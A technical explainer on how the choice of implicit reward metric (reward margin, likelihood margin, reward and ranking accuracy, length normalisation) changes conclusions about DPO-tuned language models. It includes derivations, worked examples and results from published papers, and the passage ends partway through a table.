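# How the choice of implicit reward metric changes conclusions about preference-tuned models

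## The measures, and how they can disagree about a single pair of answers

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after it has learned to answer questions from a large body of text and usually from example answers as well. The developer collects comparisons, in which a person or another model picks one of two answers to the same prompt, and adjusts the model to favour the kind of answer that was picked. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a separately trained scoring model and a fairly delicate reinforcement-learning loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on the comparisons directly, without either. DPO and its variants are now common methods for preference tuning.

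After preference tuning, a developer can check whether it worked by looking at the probabilities the tuned model gives to the two answers in each comparison. The developer can also have the model write new answers, then ask a judge whether they beat answers from another source, or pass them to a scoring model. Papers report all of these measures, often under overlapping names ("reward", "margin", "accuracy"), but the measures can disagree even on a single pair of answers, as simple arithmetic shows. Most experiments that compare them use open models of about 1 to 12 billion parameters, so their behavior on the largest systems is less certain.

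### Preference pairs, policies and log-probabilities

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). In an example from *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual page for a preference-tuning tool, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green".

Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut. For *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of open models, the developers collected four responses to each prompt and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They labeled the response with the highest mean rating "chosen" and a random one from those with lower means "rejected". So "chosen" means only that GPT-4o rated that response higher than the rejected one, which may still be perfectly good.

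The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. Products of hundreds of numbers below one are inconveniently small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

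$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the logarithms are natural. A 200-token response with a log-probability of -260 averages -1.30 per token, or a typical token probability of about 27%. No term in the sum can be positive, so long responses tend to have lower totals than short ones, whatever their quality. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of probabilities, which shrink exponentially with length.

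The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model that the policy is compared against. It is usually the model that training started from, so the policy and the reference model are identical at the first step. This is not always possible with public preference data, because the model that wrote the responses may be unavailable. For such cases, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference model by fine-tuning a language model on the chosen responses alone.

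### How DPO turns a policy into a reward

RLHF begins with an explicit reward model, which gives each prompt-response pair a single score $r(x,y)$. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates.

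Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective. Its exact solution was already known:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, shows line by line how to get round the problem. First take logarithms and solve for the reward:

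$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Then bring in the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose between two options. Under it, the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, because it depends on the prompt alone, and so it cancels. What remains is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\Delta(y)$, which is the policy's log-probability for the response minus the reference model's:

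$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This product is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(y)$$

The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed preferences under this reward, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

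When the policy and reference model are identical, both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Each training step raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with most weight on pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. In the underlying objective, a larger $\beta$ keeps the best policy closer to the reference model.

The loss in this derivation depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so, as Lambert points out, it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops more. Every policy is also, by construction, optimal for its own implicit reward. A high implicit reward is therefore evidence that the policy has moved towards a response, but only the preference labels indicate whether that response is better.

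### Margins and accuracies

The reward margin is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, that is, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$M_{\text{reward}} = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big)$$

The likelihood margin leaves the reference model out:

$$M_{\text{lik}} = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Expanding the log-ratios in the first formula shows that the reward margin equals $\beta$ times the amount by which the policy's likelihood margin exceeds the reference model's. The reward margin therefore measures how much the policy's preference has changed from the reference model's, while the likelihood margin measures the policy's current preference, including whatever it inherited. If the reference model strongly favoured the rejected response, a policy can move a long way toward the chosen response and still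 favour the rejected one.

Both have a length-normalised form, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens:

$$\bar M_{\text{reward}} = \beta\left(\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

$$\bar M_{\text{lik}} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The token count should cover exactly the tokens whose log-probabilities enter the sum. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states this explicitly, and includes the end-of-turn marker wherever the training code scores it. One marker hardly matters in a 200-token response, but it would in a one-word answer.

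All of these measures are also used as training objectives. *Tulu 3* trained its final models on the length-normalised reward margin. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) trains on the length-normalised likelihood margin, scaled by $\beta$, with an extra term requiring the chosen response to win by a set amount. Per-token differences are small, so the length-normalised objectives use a larger $\beta$. *Tulu 3* settled on 5, compared with 0.1 in its plain DPO run, and *SimPO* generally found that values between 2.0 and 2.5 worked well. A reported margin of 1.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\beta$ and whether the margin was divided by length.

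The usual reason for dividing by length is that sums favor longer responses simply because they are longer. In DPO, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so *SteadyThought* (2026) notes that the strength of the preference signal depends on response length. Meng and colleagues describe a sharper problem for likelihoods without a reference model. When the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, its total log-likelihood starts out much lower, and training on totals forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to make it higher.

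However, researchers disagree about what the per-token figure represents. Meng and colleagues prefer it partly because they argue that average log-likelihood approximately guides generation. It is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares them. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) doubt that ranking by per-token likelihood is meaningful in practice, because there is no clear way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. Chen and colleagues seem to be right about ordinary sampling. The model draws tokens one at a time, so the sum of their log-likelihoods gives the log-probability of the complete response, while the average has no such interpretation. The DPO derivation also yields a sum, without dividing by length. The per-token version is therefore a practical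 correction, though it may still be a good one.

From the margins come two accuracies. Over $N$ preference pairs, with $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{M_{\text{reward}}^{(i)} > 0\} \qquad \text{Ranking accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{M_{\text{lik}}^{(i)} > 0\}$$

Each again has a length-normalised version. Conventions differ on how to count ties, which affects reward accuracy at the start of a run. Before the first training step, every reward margin is exactly zero, so a strict inequality gives a reward accuracy of 0%. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half right, which gives 50%. Ranking accuracy is already meaningful at this point, because it equals the reference model's ranking accuracy.

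Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practically important of the two because people sample from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference. However, they do not recommend it as a measure of model quality. Sometimes the choice depends on what is available. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, notes that some published DPO models come without clear documentation of their reference model. In those cases, outsiders can compare only the policy's likelihoods.

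Training software routinely reports the reward-based quantities. Hugging Face's tool logs the average implicit reward of chosen and of rejected responses, the average reward margin, the reward accuracy and the average log-probabilities, but not ranking accuracy. The model card for *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* shows a typical result, with average implicit rewards of -0.86 for chosen and -1.53 for rejected responses, an average margin of 0.66 and a reward accuracy of 74%. Both rewards are negative, so on average the trained model gives even the chosen responses a lower log-probability than the reference model does.

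The averages in the same log can hide large differences between pairs. If every pair had the average margin of 0.66, the loss would be about 0.42. The reported loss is 0.55 because the margins vary widely and about a quarter of them are negative. The average log-probability is -336 for chosen responses and -404 for rejected ones, but this does not establish that the model usually assigns the chosen response a higher likelihood, since a minority of pairs with very long rejected responses could produce that gap on their own.

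### Off-policy and on-policy measures

All the measures so far are off-policy, meaning they score fixed responses written in advance. They only require computing the tuned model's probabilities for those responses, which is quick and involves no judge. On-policy measures score responses that the tuned model generates.

The most common on-policy measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. The judge may be a person but is usually another language model. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their models' summaries of forum posts with human-written ones. Meng and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. It also provides a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

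The other widely used on-policy measure is the average score that an explicit reward model gives to the policy's responses. In the standard design, which Razin and colleagues compare with implicit reward models, an explicit reward model is a language model with one extra layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. It can be trained on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss as DPO. If it scores pre-written pairs instead, the scores give information about the reward model but none about the policy.

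The term "on-policy" also describes training data, which can cause confusion. The *Tulu 3* data includes 19,444 pairs that its developers call on-policy, each comparing a response from the starting model with one from another model. Once training has changed the policy, neither response comes from the current policy, so a reward margin computed on these pairs is an off-policy measure.

The distinction matters because a model could do well on one side and badly on the other. Chen and colleagues observe that training a strong classifier on the preference data could maximise ranking accuracy without guaranteeing that the classifier would write good text.

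### One pair, several verdicts

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of -260 and -120. After tuning with a $\beta$ of 0.1, the policy gives them -280 and -160.

The chosen response has a log-ratio of -280 - (-260) = -20, so its implicit reward is -2.0. The rejected response has a log-ratio of -40 and an implicit reward of -4.0. The reward margin has therefore risen from zero to +2.0, and the DPO loss on this pair has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127. Going by the training log, training has clearly succeeded on this pair, which counts as correct in the reward accuracy.

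The likelihood margin was -140 under the reference model and is -120 under the trained policy. The policy still gives the rejected response a far higher probability, so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy, as it did before training.

The reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of -1.30 per token and the rejected one -1.20, so it ranked the rejected response higher. After tuning, the values were -1.40 and -1.60, which is the correct order. Someone who reports length-normalised ranking accuracy would therefore record a pair that training corrected, while someone who reports the unnormalised version would record a failure for the same model and data.

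Meanwhile, the chosen response has become less likely by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, although its log-probability has fallen by an average of only 0.10 per token. A fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss also falls is called likelihood displacement.

The two reward margins agree for this pair. The length-normalised margin is $\beta$ times the difference between -0.10 and -0.40, or +1.5 with the *Tulu 3* value of $\beta = 5$. A small change to the example makes the two margins disagree. Suppose the lengths and reference log-probabilities stay the same, but tuning makes both responses more likely, with log-ratios of +10 for the chosen response and +8 for the rejected one. The plain reward margin is 0.1 times 2, or +0.2. Per token, the chosen response has gained 10/200 = 0.05 and the rejected one 8/100 = 0.08, so the normalised margin is -0.15 with $\beta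 = 5$. Tuning has therefore lowered the plain DPO loss to 0.598 and raised the length-normalised loss to 0.771.

| Measure | First pair, before and after | Verdict | Second pair, before and after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin ($\beta$ = 0.1) | 0 → +2.0 | improved | 0 → +0.2 | improved |
| Length-normalised reward margin ($\beta$ = 5) | 0 → +1.5 | improved | 0 → -0.15 | worse |
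| Likelihood margin | -140 → -120 | still wrong | -140 → -138 | still wrong |
| Length-normalised likelihood margin | -0.10 → +0.20 | wrong, now right | -0.10 → -0.13 | wrong, and by more |
| Log-probability of chosen response | -260 → -280 | less likely | -260 → -250 | more likely |

The result for the second pair can arise systematically. If a policy has become more confident about all text of this kind, by 0.05 per token, without learning anything about which response is better, the 200-token response gains 10 and the 100-token response gains 5. The plain reward margin is then +0.5, while the length-normalised margin is zero. The plain margin would be positive on every pair with a longer chosen response, and chosen responses are usually the longer ones, according to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite. A uniform loss of confidence would make the plain margin negative on those same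 pairs. This is a good reason to look at the normalised margin alongside the plain one, at least when the two responses differ much in length.

No row of the table determines what the model will write. In the first pair, the tuned policy gives the chosen response a probability of about $10^{-122}$ and the rejected one about $10^{-69}$, so it will practically never produce either one word for word. Nearly all of its probability lies on other responses, which the table doesn't include.

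A toy example from Im and colleagues illustrates the gap. A model can give only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contain a single pair, in which B is chosen and A is rejected. Training can lower the probabilities of both A and B, and C then gains what they lose. If A falls to 0.1 and B to 0.2, the reward margin is positive and the likelihood ranking, which was wrong, becomes right. If A and B are equally long, the length-normalised measures agree with the plain ones. Yet the model now answers with C 70% of the time, and the preference data contain no information about whether C is any good.

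## What the mathematics guarantees about margins and rankings

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the pair's reward margin, so reward accuracy is the measure a low loss controls directly. A pair with a reward margin of zero or less has a loss of at least 0.693. If the average loss over a dataset is 0.07, no more than about 10% of the pairs can have a loss that high, so reward accuracy must be at least about 90%. This guarantee becomes almost useless at higher losses. The average loss of 0.55 on the Zephyr model card allows up to 79% of pairs to be wrong, while the actual share was about 26%.

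A low average loss gives no similar assurance about ranking accuracy, because the likelihood margin also depends on which response the reference model favoured and by how much. Chen and colleagues derived the exact relationship.

### How far the loss must fall before a ranking changes

Take a pair on which the reference model favours the rejected response, and let $c$ be the size of that error in log-probability:

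$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The reference model's own likelihood margin, $M_{\text{ref}}$, is then $-c$. Since the reward margin is $\beta$ times the policy's likelihood margin minus the reference model's, the DPO loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M_{\text{lik}} + c)\big)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly once $M_{\text{lik}}$ reaches zero (this proof counts ties as correct). The loss falls steadily as $M_{\text{lik}}$ rises, so exactly one value of the loss corresponds to that point. Setting $M_{\text{lik}} = 0$ gives Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues:

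$$M_{\text{lik}} \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

| Reference error $c$ | Loss needed for a correct ranking, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Loss needed, $\beta$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.474 |
| 140 | 0.0000008 | 0.220 |

An error of 50 is a total over all tokens, so in a 200-token response it amounts to only a quarter of a unit per token. The last row is the first pair from the worked example. Its final loss of 0.127 looked like clear success, but the ranking would have changed only at a loss below one millionth.

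To correct a ranking, the policy has to close the same gap of $c$ in log-probability whatever the value of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore does not make rankings easier to correct, although the right-hand column might suggest it does. The value of $\beta$ affects only the loss at which the gap closes, so losses from runs with different values of $\beta$ are not comparable.

If the reference model already favours the chosen response, $c$ is negative and the policy's ranking stays correct even at a fairly high loss. With $c = -10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it stays correct until the loss rises above 1.31. Chen and colleagues prove, as a "sanity check", that a correct reference ranking and a loss of 0.6 or less guarantee a correct policy ranking. Any loss up to 0.693 is enough, because the policy then favours the chosen response at least as strongly as the reference model does. A correct ranking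 after training may therefore come entirely from the reference model.

Other training methods have the same dependence. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, trains the policy's likelihood margin towards a fixed target, the reference model's margin plus $1/(2\tau)$, where the developer chooses $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5 above the reference margin. If the reference model favours the rejected response by a margin of more than 5, a policy with zero loss will rank the pair incorrectly. Under DPO, by contrast, a low enough loss on a pair guarantees that the policy ranks it correctly.

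### What perfect training would achieve

Theorem 4.1 gives the loss that a correct ranking requires. Theorem 3.1, from the same paper, describes where ideal training would end. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, and that the training data contain votes for both responses in that proportion. With $m$ for the reward margin, the expected loss on the pair is

$$-\alpha \log \sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(-m)$$

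This is smallest when $\sigma(m) = \alpha$, that is, when the preference probability implied by the policy matches the raters. Solving for $m$ gives $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Dividing by $\beta$ and adding the reference margin gives the ideal policy's likelihood margin:

$$M^*_{\text{lik}} = M_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

RLHF with a perfect reward model gives the same result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between the two responses is also $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective also divides it by $\beta$.

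The raters' agreement thus limits how far ideal training moves the policy. If 80% of them agree and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is $\log 4 / 0.1$, or about 13.9, so ideal training would correct a reference error of 10 but not one of 50. With 60% agreement the limit is about 4, and with 99% it is about 46. To overturn the error of 140 in the worked example, all but about one in 1.2 million raters would have to agree. Ideal training is working as intended when it leaves a large error in place, because the developer's choice of $\beta$ determines how much rater agreement it takes to override the reference model.

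Most preference datasets record only one label per pair. Taken literally, a single label means $\alpha = 1$, so the ideal reward margin is infinite and enough training would eventually correct every ranking. Chen and colleagues warn against reading one person's vote as unanimity. Real training also stops long before that limit, so Theorem 3.1 describes a target under ideal data rather than the likely result of a training run.

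They used the theorem to derive an *idealized ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs for which $M^*_{\text{lik}}$ is positive. It is meant as a ceiling for a given reference model, dataset and $\beta$. Computing it requires several votes per pair, so they used a validation set from AlpacaFarm, a collection of prompts and answers with four raters for each pair. For unanimous pairs, they gave the losing response a share of 0.001 to keep the formula finite. This arbitrary number matters a good deal because, at $\beta = 0.1$, it allows a unanimous pair to overturn a reference error of 69, whereas a three-to-one vote can overturn only 11.

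Some of the resulting ceilings look too high. For Zephyr 7B DPO, the paper gives values from 90% to 100% across five settings of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10. The lowest value should belong to $\beta = 10$, where even a unanimous preference can overturn a reference error of at most 0.69. The natural reference model, Zephyr's supervised version, ranks about 42% of these pairs correctly. To reach 90%, nearly half of all pairs would need a reference error below 0.69, summed over a whole response. Reference margins are usually far larger. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured a standard deviation of 46.7 in these margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on another preference dataset. The formula is sound, but the published ceilings probably exaggerate how far real models fall short of their true ceilings.

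### Premature satisfaction

These results concern thresholds and end points, but the path of training matters too. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is proportional to a weight:

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,(M_{\text{lik}} - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The weight is 0.5 at the first step and shrinks as the reward margin grows. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, point out that the weight can become small while the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly, which they call premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference margin is -3 and the policy's likelihood margin has risen to -1. The policy's margin is 2 higher than the reference margin, so the weight is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.119. An objective that ignored the reference model would use a weight of $\sigma(1)$, or 0.731, which is about six times as large.

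The size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$. With the same margins and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.45, barely lower than at the start. It drops to 0.119 only when the policy has gained 20 on the reference model, so the problem mainly affects pairs with reference errors above 20. At $\beta = 0.01$, which Yuan and colleagues used for their controlled comparison of DPO with their own method, the policy would have to gain 200 for the same drop.

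Whether DPO reduces the weight on this example too early also depends on the raters. A reward margin of 2 corresponds to 88% of them preferring the chosen response. If only 80% do, Theorem 3.1 puts the ideal likelihood margin at -3 + 1.39 = -1.61, so the example policy's margin of -1 is already too high. Training on all the votes would lower it. The small weight is a defect if the goal is a correct ranking or if the label is close to certain, but it is appropriate under the DPO objective when raters disagree.

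Yuan and colleagues tested whether a stronger reference model solves the problem, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with preference labels from GPT-4. They computed reference margins for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the raw model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and one with further SimPO training. The stronger versions favoured the rejected response less often, but even the SimPO version did so on about 45% of pairs. These margins use total log-probabilities without length normalisation, so in some of those pairs the model may favour the rejected response only because it is shorter.

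Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference model may disagree with a label because the label is wrong. A weak gradient then limits the damage. Their method treats every negative reference margin as zero, which strengthens the gradient on all of those pairs, including the mislabeled ones.

### When the policy cannot express the right reward

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the policy can freely adjust the probabilities in each pair. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible combinations of prompt and response, so a change that makes one response more likely will also affect others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO does under this constraint.

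Each setting of the parameters defines a set of implicit rewards. DPO selects the setting whose predicted preferences are closest to the raters', giving more weight to comparisons that occur more often. If some setting matches the true rewards exactly, DPO finds it and produces the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise, the result depends on which comparisons are common in the data.

Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, which makes all three equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so no value of $\theta$ makes both more likely than in the reference model.

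Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 is better by one unit of reward, so raters prefer it 73% of the time. DPO matches this rate when the gap between the two implicit rewards is 1. That gap equals $\beta\theta$, so training sets $\theta$ to $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, the three probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. Response 2, the best of the three, is now the least likely, and the average true reward has fallen from 2 to 1.968. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move $\theta$ in the opposite direction, to about -0.05, because it optimizes the average reward directly.

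The paper's general analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate for large $\beta$, but the reversal in this example happens at any $\beta$. It also doesn't require an extreme imbalance in how often each pair is compared. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the reversal occurs once comparisons between responses 1 and 3 make up about 65% of the data. When all three comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the right direction.

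In this example, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can both be nearly perfect while the model's average response gets worse. The reference model has no preference among the responses, so the reward margin is $\beta$ times the likelihood margin, and the two accuracies always coincide. Suppose that 98% of the pairs compare responses 1 and 3, the rest are split evenly, and the label always goes to the response with the higher true reward. After the reversal, both accuracies are 98%, so a developer who watched either of them would think training had gone almost perfectly.

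It is unclear how often large models run into this problem. Gopalan and colleagues chose an example whose policy has only one parameter, and a network with billions has much more freedom. RLHF has a similar weakness when its reward model cannot represent the true rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the methods theoretically and concludes that RLHF, DPO and an online form of DPO can each perform best, depending on the type of misspecification.

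### Whether DPO and RLHF agree

Yang and colleagues make a broader claim, that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the reference model meets a certain condition. With $\Delta r$ for the true reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, every pair must satisfy

$$M_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\Delta r$ equals $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, so this condition is the same as requiring $M^*_{\text{lik}}$ to be positive in Theorem 3.1, which means the ideal RLHF policy must rank every pair correctly. Yang and colleagues argue that when a pair fails the condition, RLHF produces a policy that does not favour the chosen response, whereas DPO keeps raising the likelihood margin. The two methods would then be optimising different things.

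This conflicts with Theorem 3.1, under which the two methods share an optimum whatever the reference model prefers. The conflict arises because Yang and colleagues make different assumptions about the labels in their two proofs. To prove that the methods agree under the condition, they need votes in their true proportions, because only then does the RLHF solution minimise the DPO loss. To prove that the methods disagree without the condition, they assume that the chosen response wins every time, then show that making it slightly more likely than it is under the RLHF solution lowers the DPO loss.

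With one-sided labels, however, that adjustment lowers the loss on any pair, including pairs that satisfy the condition. Regardless of the reference margin, DPO and RLHF have different optima when labels are one-sided and the same optimum when votes appear in their true proportions, so the "if and only if" does not hold as stated. The paper concedes part of this in an appendix, which notes that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid whatever the sign of the ideal policy's likelihood margin.

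The condition does determine whether the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly. Yang and colleagues also show that, as $\beta$ becomes very large, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches $\max(0,\, M_{\text{ref}} - M_{\text{lik}})$. This limit is zero as soon as the policy's margin matches the reference model's, even if both are negative. They use the term "undesirable solution space" for policies whose likelihood margin is above the reference model's but below zero. These are exactly the cases that reward accuracy counts as successes and ranking accuracy counts as failures.

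They report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. This is almost the same as the share of pairs on which the reference model favours the rejected response, because $\Delta r/\beta$ averages only 0.20 while the reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.7. The two shares were also close for a reference model that they deliberately worsened by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, with 53.2% of margins negative and 52.9% of pairs violating the condition.

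An average $\Delta r/\beta$ of 0.20 implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then pick the chosen response about 50.5% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. The reward scores were probably on a different scale from real preferences. If 80% of raters agreed on each pair, $\Delta r/\beta$ would be 13.9. Assuming the reference margins are roughly normally distributed, about a third of pairs would then violate the condition, which is still a lot but a noticeably smaller problem than the paper suggests.

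### Reward accuracy against ranking accuracy

These theorems show that the two accuracies can differ, and by how much, but none of them connects either accuracy to the text a model writes. Choosing between the two accuracies takes a further argument.

The argument for ranking accuracy is that people sample from the policy alone, and it is convincing for short answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is "No", and the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 98% and "No" 2%. After tuning, the model gives "Yes" 80% and "No" 20%. The reward margin is positive, so reward accuracy counts the pair as a success. But the model still answers incorrectly four times out of five, and ranking accuracy correctly counts the pair as a failure.

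The argument is much weaker for long answers, as one of Chen and colleagues' own examples illustrates. In a conversation about VPN services, the user has just decided to consult a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters gives the short reply a log-probability 457.6 higher. Chen and colleagues rightly list this pair among those that are hard to learn, but it is doubtful that a model should learn to make the chosen response the more probable one. If the model gave "You're welcome." a probability of 1%, it would have to produce the advice word for word at least 1% of the time, which would mean it had memorised the paragraph.

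A particular good answer can rightly have a very low likelihood, either because it is unusual or because there are so many other good answers. Suppose a policy gives a curt, unhelpful reply 1% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among $10^{24}$ good answers. Any pair that compares one of those answers with the curt reply still counts as an error in ranking accuracy, because the curt reply is more likely than any single good answer.

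Length normalisation can help here. If the good answers have 100 tokens and the curt reply has 4, their log-probabilities per token are about -0.55 and -1.15, so the length-normalised ranking is correct. But normalisation only works when length is the main reason for the gap. It would not correct the ranking of a good answer that is improbable because its wording or approach is unusual.

Reward accuracy deals with both cases by subtracting the reference model's log-probability. This cancels whatever makes a long or unusual answer improbable under both models and leaves the change that tuning produced. Reward accuracy is therefore the better test of whether a model has learned from the preference labels on long, open-ended answers. But the subtraction also cancels the reference model's real mistakes, as in the yes-or-no question.

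DPO also optimises something close to reward accuracy, so high accuracy on the training pairs mostly confirms that the optimiser worked. High accuracy on held-out pairs is better evidence of learning, though it does not rule out likelihood displacement.

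## Scoring the same finished models with different measures

Researchers can test how much the choice of measure matters by computing a finished model's log-probabilities once, on a fixed set of preference pairs, and putting them through different formulas. Any difference in the result then comes from the formula. Several papers contain such comparisons, usually in passing, and in some of them changing the formula changes the result far more than preference tuning did.

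### Ranking accuracy with and without length normalisation

Chen and colleagues computed ranking accuracy for four public tuned models on the AlpacaFarm pairs, excluding pairs on which the raters split evenly. They compared each result with the idealized ranking accuracy, the upper limit that follows from Theorem 3.1.

| Model | Accuracy, total log-probability | Median ceiling | Accuracy, per token | Median ceiling |
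|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

By total log-probability, all four models do worse than a coin toss. Per token, all four do slightly better than one.

Chen and colleagues call the distance to the median ceiling the alignment gap, and report that it runs from 19 to 59 percentage points. Much of that range comes from the formula, since length normalisation narrows the gap by 13 to 15 points for three of the models and by 34 for Gemma, where more than half of the change is a fall in the ceiling. The ceilings are less reliable than the measured accuracies. They are probably too high, and each median covers five values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10. Because a smaller $\beta$ always raises the ceiling, the median is the ceiling at $\beta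 = 1$, which is ten times the value that many DPO runs use.

The accuracies cross 50% because of length. Totals favour the shorter response, which is more often the rejected one in most preference datasets. At -1.3 per token, an extra 50 tokens lower the chosen response's total by 65, and a difference in quality will seldom offset that much.

If this explanation is right, the unnormalised score should depend mainly on the dataset and hardly at all on the model, and the full results show this pattern. Chen and colleagues list scores for 14 models, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference tuning, and Zephyr before and after DPO. Each cell below gives the accuracy by total log-probability, then by log-probability per token.

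| Dataset | GPT-2 | Zephyr before DPO | Zephyr after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 40.2% / 50.2% | 41.5% / 54.5% | 42.1% / 54.3% |
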